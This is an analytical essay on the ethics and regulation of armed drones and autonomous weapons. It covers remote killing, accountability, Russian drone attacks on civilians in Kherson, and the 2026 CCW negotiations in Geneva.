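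Rare errors become more likely to matter when many drones are in use. Suppose 1,000 drones patrol a border all year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Together they fly 8.76 million hours, so they would raise about nine false alarms. If a person checks each alarm and catches nine out of ten false ones, fewer than one a year leads to a shot, on average. Removing that check would save seconds in a real attack but produce about ten times as many accidental shots.

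People sometimes catch a machine's errors, but not always. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. In 2003, however, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British jet as an incoming missile, and its crew approved the shot that killed both airmen. The Iranian crew that shot down an airliner in 2020 also had a person deciding whether to fire, under great pressure and with very little time.

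In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz argues that fear of losing a very fast war could make a crisis less stable. A government that expects to be overwhelmed in minutes may attack first or hand more decisions to software. He also notes that armies have good reason to avoid weapons they cannot control, since an unpredictable drone can attack its own side. That reluctance may slow the spread of autonomy in peacetime, but it is likely to weaken when an army is losing.

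The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame set in East Asia in which several countries relied heavily on autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports that the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. It also warns that machines may be worse than people at noticing when an opponent is trying to calm a crisis. The wargame shows one way such a crisis could develop, but not how likely that is, because its designers had to guess how future weapons would behave.

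Combat provides almost no evidence on whether autonomous drones could set off an exchange between automated forces. The drone attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia came years into a war, and neither set off such an exchange. The danger is greater where armed systems might face each other before a war, such as in the Taiwan Strait or along the Korean border.

### Could machines be better at holding fire?

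A soldier who thinks someone is about to shoot has to fire quickly or risk dying. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine doesn't need to protect itself, so its makers can program it to wait, even if the enemy may destroy it. This extends Lin-Greenberg's idea that remote control can help governments show restraint to the weapons themselves.

The risk of waiting to fire depends on what the drones are protecting. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones would lose 60 if the enemy fired first, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy is about to fire. The expected loss from waiting is 12 drones, worth $6,000 at $500 each, which is trivial compared with the risk of starting a war by mistake. If the drones are guarding a ship with 5,000 people aboard, the same delay could kill thousands of people, and a commander may choose to let the drones fire immediately.

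The enemy also has to believe that the drones will wait. A swarm programmed to wait looks the same from outside as one programmed to attack at the first warning, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. A government that programs its drones to wait may therefore still face an opponent that fears a surprise attack and has set its own drones to fire first.

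## Is it wrong to kill without being at risk, or to leave the killing to a machine?

A commander can let a drone wait under fire because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Many people find this safety troubling because they feel it is wrong to kill from a place where no one can strike back. Their objection would apply even if drones made war no more likely and killed no bystanders. Software that selects targets raises the further moral question of whether a person must make the decision to kill.

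### A duty to protect one's own soldiers

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gave the best-known defence of remote killing in his 2010 paper *Moral Predators*. He thinks that a state fighting for a just cause has a duty to use drones. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the rule behind this, which Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

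1. Someone who orders another person to do something good must not expose that person to a risk of death that does nothing to help, unless the safer method would be unjust or make the world worse.
2. A drone protects its crew from risks that the pilot of a crewed aircraft would face.
3. The drone can carry out the mission as justly as the crewed aircraft.
4. The commander must therefore send the drone.

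Commanders clearly shouldn't waste soldiers' lives. An officer who has a bomb-disposal robot but sends a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand wrongs that soldier. Some drones protect their crews better than others. A Reaper pilot in Nevada is safe, but pilots of first-person-view drones work near the front, where the enemy hunts them.

Whether drones are used as justly as jets is a factual question, and the evidence conflicts. Strawser told a newspaper in 2012 that drones were "all upside", a remark that Salon (2012) repeated. He is more careful in a summary quoted in First Things' *Drone use is or at least can be moral* (2012), where he calls drones morally preferable if they distinguish combatants from civilians better than less precise weapons that put their operators at greater risk. Larry Lewis found that drones in Afghanistan harmed far more civilians than jets did. If that held generally,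 Strawser's argument would fail for missions of that kind.

The argument also applies only to missions that are already justified, so it cannot help a leader decide whether to attack. It offers only limited support for buying more drones, because the same money might save more soldiers if the army spent it on armour or medical care.

### Must soldiers be in danger to have a right to kill?

Enemy soldiers are permitted to kill a conscript even if he has done nothing wrong. The American legal philosopher Paul Kahn explains this by saying that soldiers threaten each other, so each kills in self-defence. *War Between Corporate Subjects* (Library of Social Science, 2015) reprints a passage in which he writes that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

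Kahn's *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) argues that a government has good reason to make its soldiers safer, but that soldiers who are completely safe can no longer claim to be defending themselves. Kahn concludes that war must then become policing, with different institutions and different rules for using force. Police have to act on evidence about a particular person, and they normally try to arrest him first.

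Snipers are a problem for this argument, because a hidden sniper who shoots a sleeping soldier is in no danger from him. Olsthoorn recounts that the writer Robert Graves, while a soldier in the First World War, decided not to shoot an enemy who was bathing. Michael Walzer sympathises with soldiers who hold back like this, but notes that the rules of war do not require it. Artillery crews also kill people who cannot see them. Strawser regards drones as a further step in the long history of distancing soldiers from their enemies, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

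In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf defends Kahn's reasoning but accepts that every army seeks an advantage and that few wars have been evenly matched. He requires mutual risk only between the two sides as a whole. On that view, the sniper may shoot because the enemy can attack the sniper's army, and drone pilots in Ukraine may kill for the same reason.

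High-altitude bombing can still fail Kaempf's test. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo, and enemy fire killed none of its aircrew. If mutual risk is necessary, that campaign was as objectionable as drone strikes in Yemen, although its jets had pilots. The objection therefore applies to one-sided wars, with or without drones. And if danger to the attacker created the right to kill, a state could make a doubtful strike more acceptable by putting a volunteer aboard the drone, even though the people underneath would be no safer.

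Defence of others explains these cases better. A police marksman on a roof may shoot a man who is about to kill a hostage, even though the marksman is safe. A Reaper crew protecting a patrol under fire is in a similar position. But a crew that kills a man asleep in a village is not protecting anyone from an immediate attack. Kahn's comparison with policing is persuasive in such cases, because the state has to show what the man would otherwise have done and why it could not have stopped him another way.

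### Is it still combat?

In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou asks whether killing without risk of being killed counts as war, a question central to the book, according to Jadaliyya. He argues that such killing turns combat into "a campaign of what is, quite simply, slaughter" (quoted in *Hellfire from Paradise Ranch*). He compares it to a manhunt, in which the prey can hide but cannot fight back.

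Calling a drone strike a hunt does not settle whether it is wrong, since commandos sent to kill the same man would also be hunting him. McMahan's *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* notes that armies also use drones in ordinary battles, so an objection to targeted killing is not necessarily an objection to remote weapons. A teacher of military ethics at the French academy of Saint-Cyr complains in La Vie des idées that activist books such as Chamayou's caricature their opponents.

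As the comparison with hunting suggests, a drone's target may have no way to surrender. Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an unarmed American drone in 1991, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones. Both groups could do so because troops were close enough to take them prisoner. A man targeted by a Reaper in a remote valley may have no troops nearby to accept his surrender.

### Who bears the risk instead?

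Protecting soldiers can put civilians at greater risk. NATO pilots flew high over Kosovo to avoid anti-aircraft missiles, and only about 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles NATO used were precision weapons. According to Olsthoorn, the war killed about 500 civilians. Some of the dead were ethnic Albanians, the people NATO had gone to war to protect. McMahan argues that NATO would have killed fewer civilians if it had flown lower and used ground troops.

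Walzer thinks that soldiers who don't intend to kill civilians must still try to reduce the harm to them, and accept some extra danger themselves if necessary. Drones can often avoid this trade-off because they can fly low and slowly with no one aboard. Olsthoorn argues that an army that refused drones might put its pilots and local people at greater risk just to prove its courage.

His reply works well when the alternative to a drone is a jet, but less well when it is a patrol. Suppose a drone strike on a house would kill an average of two villagers, while a raid would kill an average of 0.2 villagers and 0.5 soldiers. Walzer's rule favours the raid, and Strawser's allows it because the danger to the soldiers has a purpose. The two philosophers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both would need to know what a raid could achieve.

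Strawser has said that drones could be a great moral improvement on the bombing of earlier eras. *Theory of the drone 12*, a commentary on Chamayou's book, reports that Chamayou dismisses this comparison as misleading. A government choosing how to attack one man today would not otherwise flatten his city, so doing less harm than a 1940s bomber is a very low standard for a drone.

### Last resort and proportionality

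The just war tradition requires that going to war be a last resort and also proportionate, meaning that the expected good must outweigh the expected harm to everyone, including foreigners.

Drones can make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate by reducing the intervening state's losses. Suppose an intervention would do 100 points of good, 60 points of harm to foreigners and 50 points of harm to the intervening state. The total harm is 110, so the war is disproportionate. If drones cut the state's own losses to 10, the total falls to 70 and the war becomes proportionate. The lower threshold for using force does not violate proportionality here, because the war has become less harmful.

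If the intervention would do only 40 points of good, it still fails the test, which is as strict with drones as without them. But a leader who ignores harm to foreigners may launch it anyway, because drones remove a selfish reason to obey the test. This is the moral hazard problem described earlier.

The last-resort condition also applies however easy a strike is to carry out. The US Coast Guard was still arresting suspected smugglers while American forces blew up other boats, so it is hard to call the killings a last resort, whatever aircraft carried them out. Long surveillance can make the condition harder to meet, because it gives a government more time to try something else.

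So drones do not force a leader to break either condition, which may be enough for someone judging a single strike. But a parliament deciding whether to buy a fleet also has to consider how future leaders will probably use it. If drones make the conditions easier to break, those conditions will protect fewer people.

### What operators see and feel

*Drones, Distance, and Death* separates whether distance changes what people are permitted to do from whether it changes how they perceive their duties. Few people think distance itself excuses anything, since killing someone with poison sent by post is still murder. But distance might stop a pilot from noticing that the people on the screen are human.

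The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who worked with Vietnam veterans, feared that technology could remove a fighter so far from his victim that the victim hardly existed for him psychologically. A drone pilot in Qatar later told the political scientist Peter Singer, "It's like a video game." Olsthoorn, who cites both, doubts that most drone pilots experience their work this way. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, studied British Reaper teams and concluded that they may be less detached than the crew of a low-flying Tornado jet. A Reaper crew may watch a man with his children for weeks, see his body after the strike, and then drive home to their own families.

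The New Inquiry's *Droning On* reports Chamayou's suspicion that talk of operators' trauma lets people describe killing from safety as brave, and his claim that no operator had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Research by the US Air Force suggests that the problem is real but less common than among ground troops. In a survey of about 1,100 drone operators, published in 2014, roughly 4 per cent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest the disorder. A 2013 study of medical records found that drone pilots had mental health problems about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. Both studies may miss people who hide their symptoms to keep flying.

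An operator's distress is evidence that the operator is not completely detached, but it is not evidence that a strike was right, because a pilot may suffer or sleep well afterward whether or not the attack was justified.

### Living under drones

Drones also affect the people who live under them. In 2012 law clinics at Stanford and New York University published *Living Under Drones*, which drew on more than 130 interviews about Pakistan's tribal areas. People described avoiding funerals and other gatherings, keeping children home from school, and hesitating to help the wounded in case a second missile followed. A Pakistani charity that represented victims helped find the interviewees, who had therefore probably suffered more than most residents. Shah's interviewees viewed drones more favourably, but they were not a random sample either.

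David Rohde, an American reporter whom the Taliban held captive in the area, also described the sound of drones as terrifying. His account is harder to dismiss because he had no reason to help the Taliban's case.

Some of this fear comes from prolonged surveillance, the feature of drones that advocates value most. A jet drops its bombs and leaves, but a Reaper may circle for most of the day so that its crew can tell fighters from civilians. Everyone below can hear it, including people the crew would never attack. Comparisons that count only deaths and injuries omit this fear. Causing it might be justified if the surveillance prevents a massacre, but any judgement of proportionality should take it into account.

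### Kherson

Russian drone pilots have used the clear pictures from their cameras to kill civilians on purpose. The Ukrainian city of Kherson lies across the Dnipro River from Russian positions. According to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025), Russian drones began systematically attacking civilians there and in nearby villages in July 2024. Investigators interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos, establishing where 124 of them were filmed.

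The pilots mostly used commercial quadcopters that Russian forces had modified to drop explosives. They usually attacked in daylight and could see whom they were attacking. Some waited until a car stopped and its passengers opened the doors, which probably made the blast deadlier. In one village a drone set fire to an ambulance that had come for an injured woman, and its driver burned to death. Telegram channels linked to Russian units posted the footage, often with music, and announced that anything moving in a "red zone" was a target. By May 2025 the attacks had killed almost 150 people.

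The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and murder as a crime against humanity. It could not check Russia's allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the same province, because Russia did not cooperate. UN News (2025) reported that by October 2025 the commission had documented attacks along more than 300 km of the river and found that Russia was also forcing people out.

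Older people suffer most because they tend to stay behind. *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), reports that aid workers and medical staff could not pass safely through some villages. Human Rights Watch found that when residents of Kherson go out, they listen for buzzing and look for trees to hide under.

The attacks have continued. In August 2026 a video showed a drone attacking a vegetable seller (Dias (2026), *Videos shows drone attacking vegetable vendor in Ukraine*). The governor of Kherson province said in October that Russia was making up to 6,500 drone strikes a week there (Mukhina (2026), *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*). The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified that short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across the country that month (*Protection of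 Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026)). Casualties in Kherson province were lower than in previous months, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire.

Precision makes accidents rarer, but it also helps a pilot who wants to kill civilians. A drone pilot can follow a single cyclist down a street, which an artillery crew can't do. McMahan argues that a better view lets operators make morally informed decisions, but the pilots in Kherson had that view and attacked civilians anyway. Strawser's duty doesn't apply to them, because it covers only people pursuing a good goal.

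### Could a machine obey the law better?

Strawser's principle might also favour autonomous weapons, since they would let armies move first-person-view pilots away from the front, but only if the software acted as justly as the pilots do. Ronald Arkin thinks it could eventually act more justly.

Arkin argues that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge, which machines do not feel. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

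His solution is an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack before the weapon can fire. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a rule, such as a ban on firing near a hospital, or that lacks a positive order covering that kind of target. It then estimates the harm to civilians, compares this with the military value that people have assigned to the target, and searches for a less damaging way to attack. The weapon fires only if the governor finds an acceptable option.

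The governor relies on the information it receives, so if the software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, every later check will use the wrong facts. The law's ban on "excessive" civilian harm is also hard to program, because the value of destroying a bridge may change within an hour and the governor would still apply a figure that someone entered earlier.

Arkin's comparison is also weaker when the human is a remote pilot. A machine might well do better than a frightened 19-year-old at a checkpoint. But a remote pilot is often already safe and can wait, so remote piloting provides much of the same benefit while leaving the decision to a person. Pilots can still be angry or cruel, and a governor might have stopped the attacks in Kherson. But commanders who wanted those attacks would not have installed one, and they could have told the software to attack every vehicle in the red zone.

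### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagines an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers could not predict this mistake, and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

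The military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied in 2013 that people still decide how to program the weapon and where to send it. A commander who launches it into a crowded market, knowing it cannot tell shoppers from fighters, commits a war crime. The same reasoning applies to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because Russian operators chose the station even if software chose the point of impact.

Schmitt's answer covers intentional and reckless use, but not a weapon that passes careful tests and then fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary weapons leave similar gaps in accountability. People made every decision in the 2021 Kabul strike that killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon punished nobody. A state can still owe compensation when no individual is guilty. But autonomy may make such cases more common, because each programmer, tester and commander contributes only part of the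 decision.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that whether a weapon distributes risk fairly among the people it affects matters more than whether anyone is to blame for the deaths it causes. If soldiers at checkpoints wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 1,000 encounters and machines would kill four, replacing the soldiers saves six people, even if nobody is to blame for the four deaths. But a weapon that kills fewer civilians per encounter can still kill more in total if armies use it more. If the army sets up more checkpoints because machines are cheap, and has 5,000 encounters instead of 1,000, the machines kill 20 civilians.

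### Is it an insult to be killed by software?

Some critics think autonomous killing would be wrong even if it saved lives. Christof Heyns argued in a 2013 UN report that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not decide whether people live. On this view, killing someone because software matched them to a profile treats them as an object. In the 28-country Ipsos survey described earlier, about two-thirds of those who opposed autonomous weapons said letting machines kill crosses a moral line.

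Sparrow makes a version of this argument in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. He concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he thinks such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity. A soldier who aims at someone can at least recognise another person and decide not to fire.

An artillery shell cannot respect the people it kills either, and the crew that fires it may never see them. Sparrow accepts that the strongest form of his argument depends on treating the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the person who launched it did the killing, and what matters is how much that person knew. Someone who sends drones against a tank formation has made a decision about those crews. Someone who sends them to kill everyone in an area, as reportedly happened near Bakhmut, has made hardly any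 decision about the individuals there, which is also a fault of blind shelling.

The dignity objection also has to be weighed against the lives that machines might save. Most people would expect a villager to prefer a 1 per cent chance of being killed by a machine's mistake to a 3 per cent chance of being killed by a soldier's. Casualty figures cannot settle the disagreement, though, because defenders of the objection can answer that some treatment is wrong even when it produces better results, as many people believe about torture.

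### What if the weapon never made a mistake?

"Perfectly accurate" could mean that a weapon always hits whatever its user chooses, or that it kills only people whom the law of war allows its user to attack. A weapon that was perfectly accurate in the first sense would have made the attacks in Kherson worse. The table uses the second, stricter meaning.

| Objection | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
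| Civilians bear the risk instead of soldiers | Mostly no | No civilians die, but they may still live in fear |
| The attacker is in no danger | Yes | Accuracy does not put the attacker at risk |
| Leaders use force too readily | Yes | Leaders may find a war without civilian deaths easier to start |
| Nobody answers for a machine's mistakes | Mostly no | The weapon makes no unlawful attacks by mistake |
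| Machines should not decide who dies | Yes | The objection never depended on mistakes |
| Soldiers can no longer refuse | Yes | A lawful target may still be someone a soldier would spare |

The objection that drones make leaders more willing to use force has the most serious consequences. When a country invades its neighbour, the law of war lets the invaders attack the neighbour's soldiers, even though the invasion is illegal. An aggressor with a perfect weapon could kill thousands of those soldiers without harming any civilians or breaking the rules on how to fight.

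## Can rules limit the dangers without giving up the weapons?

Better engineering cannot remove every danger, because even a weapon that never made a mistake could make leaders readier to use force. Governments could keep the weapons and change the rules for using, selling and programming them, but each rule would address only some of the dangers. A law that makes a president ask permission before a strike would not stop rebels from building their own drones, and a ban on software that selects targets would not have stopped the pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson.

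### Asking permission first

American presidents have avoided votes in Congress by arguing that attacks which endanger few or no Americans are not "hostilities". Congress could settle the dispute by defining the word. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act, which would have counted as hostilities any use of lethal force by American forces, including force "deployed remotely". The bill, which did not pass, would also have shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days and cut off money for operations Congress had not approved.

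A compulsory vote would add a political burden to the decision rule described earlier. In the invented example, the leader attacks with drones if the expected benefit exceeds 14 points, but with crewed aircraft only if it exceeds 39. Suppose the leader counts the burden of winning a vote and defending the attack in public as 12 points. The threshold for a drone strike then rises to 26, which restores about half the restraint that danger to pilots used to provide. The leader still attacks the camp, worth 30, but no longer attacks a target worth 20.

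Lawmakers may also approve too much. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with no end date and no list of countries. Presidents have relied on that law ever since, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Lucas Schleusener proposes that authority to use semi-autonomous weapons should lapse every two years unless Congress renews it. A president would then need a majority to continue, whereas without an expiry date opponents need a majority to stop him, or two-thirds of both houses if he vetoes their resolution.

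A legislature can authorise a campaign in advance without voting on each target. This addresses the usual objection to requiring a vote, which is that a government that has found a bomb-maker may have only an hour to act. Britain's parliament approved air strikes in Syria by 397 votes to 223 in December 2015, little more than three months after a British drone killed Reyaad Khan there. A rule requiring a vote might therefore have delayed that strike without preventing it.

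### Publishing the results

Publishing casualties targets moral hazard more directly than a vote does, because the political damage to the leader rises with the harm. A vote adds the same 12 points of political damage whether the camp is in a desert or beside a village. In the earlier example, the attack does 40 points of harm to villagers, but the leader counts only 8. If reliable casualty reports made the leader count 30, the total weighed against the attack would be 36, including 6 for fuel and weapons, and the leader would not order it. The leader would still attack an equally valuable camp with no villagers nearby.

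The United States has both expanded and cut back what it discloses about drone strikes. In July 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish each year how many strikes it had carried out outside the main war zones and how many people they had killed. Trump cancelled that requirement in March 2019. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to report on civilians killed in its operations, but it did not cover the CIA. Schleusener points out that drone strikes have moved between military and intelligence authorities with different standards of openness. A duty to report every strike, whichever agency carried it out, would prevent the government from avoiding disclosure by moving strikes to another agency.

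Outsiders cannot check casualty totals without knowing at least the date and place of each strike, the number of dead and the reason for counting each person as a fighter. They also need to reach witnesses. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the Kabul strike of August 2021 "righteous". *New York Times* reporters then interviewed relatives and colleagues of the aid worker it killed and studied security camera footage, and within three weeks of the strike the Pentagon admitted its mistake. Such an investigation would be harder in a mountain village in Yemen, which few reporters can reach.

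The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane made the fullest proposal for outside review in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* (2015). States that joined would accept limits on lethal drone strikes and publish information about their strikes. An international ombudsperson with wide powers would investigate suspected breaches. Buchanan and Keohane propose starting with an informal agreement, which governments could set up and revise without waiting years for a treaty.

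No group of states has created such a body. The proposal's main weakness is that an ombudsperson would need intelligence that governments hide even from their own lawmakers, as Britain did from its parliament's intelligence committee after Khan's death. The ombudsperson could at least publish a government's refusal to cooperate, which might embarrass a democracy. The proposal suits campaigns of a few hundred strikes, such as the one in Pakistan, but no office could examine the 200,000 successful strikes that Ukraine counted in June 2026 alone.

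Openness also has drawbacks. Pakistan tolerated American strikes partly because it could deny having agreed to them, and publishing each one might have forced it to withdraw its consent. Withdrawal would have prevented some civilian deaths from strikes, but if Mir and Moore are right that the campaign halved militant attacks in the affected area, it would also have allowed more deaths from those attacks.

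Schleusener's other proposals are meant to prevent harm before a strike. Before deploying a new remote or AI-enabled weapon, agencies would have to certify publicly how they would protect civilians, and an independent inspector general would review the certificate. A named person would have to decide on each lethal action and record the reasons. An attack on a civilian boat would require a public report by a fixed deadline. These rules would make it harder for officials to divide responsibility among so many people that nobody is accountable for a death, but a named official could still make a reckless decision.

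### Controlling sales

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime agreed to refuse most sales of drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. That limit covers the Reaper, but not the Shahed, first-person-view drones, or Turkey's TB2, which carries about 150 kg. The regime's strictest rule therefore never covered most of the drones that have changed recent wars. The United States eased its own export rules in 2020, and in September 2025 began reviewing sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

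Suppose 20 countries ask the United States for armed drones, it refuses them all, and 16 buy from China or Turkey instead. The refusals reduce the number of new owners by four, but the United States loses influence over the other 16 because it cannot withhold spare parts for aircraft it did not sell. A refusal can still be right if the buyer plans to bomb its own citizens, because a government has reason not to take part in a crime even when another seller will.

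The main sellers would do more to slow the spread if they jointly refused to sell large drones, because these need ground stations, trained crews and years of maintenance. In 2016 the United States persuaded more than 40 countries to sign a declaration on responsible exports of armed drones, but China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

Parts for small drones are harder to control. China dominates the market for them, and its limits on exports of drones and components since 2023 probably matter more than any other country's. The cheap Nvidia computers in the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia reached Russia despite American sanctions, and the same kind of computer also runs warehouse robots. Controls on such goods can raise the price of drones and slow their production, which may help in a war, but they can't keep drones from a determined buyer.

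### What should a rule on autonomy forbid?

The ICRC wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour the user cannot adequately predict, such as a drone whose software keeps learning after launch. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles, within limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians, and with a person able to intervene.

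If the Ukrainian developer's account is true, the drones near Bakhmut targeted soldiers, so the ban on targeting people would forbid them. That ban would not cover the drone that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which was reportedly looking for propane tanks, but a rule against using such weapons around civilians would. The ban on targeting people would restrict armies heavily, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets in Ukraine. A ban on unpredictable weapons would restrict them less, since they already have reason to avoid those weapons.

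Other governments would rather require human control than ban a type of weapon, but it is hard to say how much control is enough. At consultations before the experts' March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks. Others complained that the draft had lost earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability.

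Human approval of attacks can become a formality. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds checking each man whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examined each target independently. Drone swarms would make the problem worse. If 100 drones each propose a target in a ten-minute attack, a single supervisor has six seconds for each. A useful rule would therefore have to limit how many attacks one person may approve in a given time and state what that person must be able to see.

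Pentagon Directive 3000.09 regulates how the military approves and tests autonomous weapons. Under its 2023 text, senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some weapons that people supervise, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The directive can cover details that a treaty would probably miss, such as retesting a weapon after a software change. But it binds only the Pentagon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, as the White House ordered in 2026.

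### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon and decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In a report adopted on 4 September 2026, its experts accepted that states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They also accepted that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had agreed on no prohibitions.

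Supporters of a treaty thought this was enough to begin negotiating. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the governments that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

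The conference opened on 16 November with several rival plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty soonest. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed allowing a year longer.

| Plan | What experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
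|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 days a year |

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had listed a large majority of members as supporting a treaty, though according to the legal news site Jurist, the count included states that were only open to negotiating. Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how that majority gave ground on the last night. It accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts in place of its "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still required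 experts to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

Under the adopted mandate, the experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" setting out how the law of war applies to these weapons. The previous mandate, reprinted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2025), required only "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts will also consider whether the law of war needs to develop further, and in 2028 they must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

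The Swiss foreign ministry called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss are right that experts will now draft a whole text, but the recommendation in 2028 also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol then as easily as in 2026.

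### Why the objectors object

The United States argued before the conference that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia holds that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Jurist also reports that Russia cited an earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

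Some of this is persuasive. A definition written in 2028 may fit the drones of 2035 badly, and the law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of existing law assumed people would make those judgements, and that a specific ban leaves less room for argument. The flexibility the United States values would also let a government drop a rule when it became inconvenient. The claim about protecting civilians has not been tested in public.

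A harder objection comes from states that might sign a protocol. 日本時事新聞 argues that one without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. Japan would then be the only one holding back, which is the worst position in the hypothetical arms race.

### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can sometimes tell two similar weapons apart by measuring them. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them with a detector that measured the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable test for AI. Inspectors could open up a drone and see its camera and computer, but its owner could install different software the next day.

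In a 2013 paper, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. An army would record the video and the human command behind each attack, and a program would turn the record into a short code. The army would give inspectors only the code, which reveals no secrets. If inspectors later asked to see the record, they could run the program on it again and compare the codes, which would differ if the record had been changed. Inspectors could detect a doctored record this way, but not an attack the army never recorded. They also could not tell whether the person who gave the command had thought about it.

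Rules on strikes and sales are easier to check, but states might not obey them in a war. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Rule | Could outsiders check it? | Would it bind a state at war? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval | Yes, unless the strikes are secret | Yes, but most legislatures would approve defence against an invasion |
| Casualty reports | Partly, from witnesses, videos and satellite images | Badly, because governments hide mistakes and strikes are too numerous |
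| Export limits | Fairly well, from wreckage and serial numbers | Weakly, because suppliers want their side to win |
| Ban on targeting people | Hardly, because software is easy to change | Doubtful if the enemy ignores it |
| Human choice of each target | Partly, from sealed records | More likely if the choice can come before jamming cuts the link |

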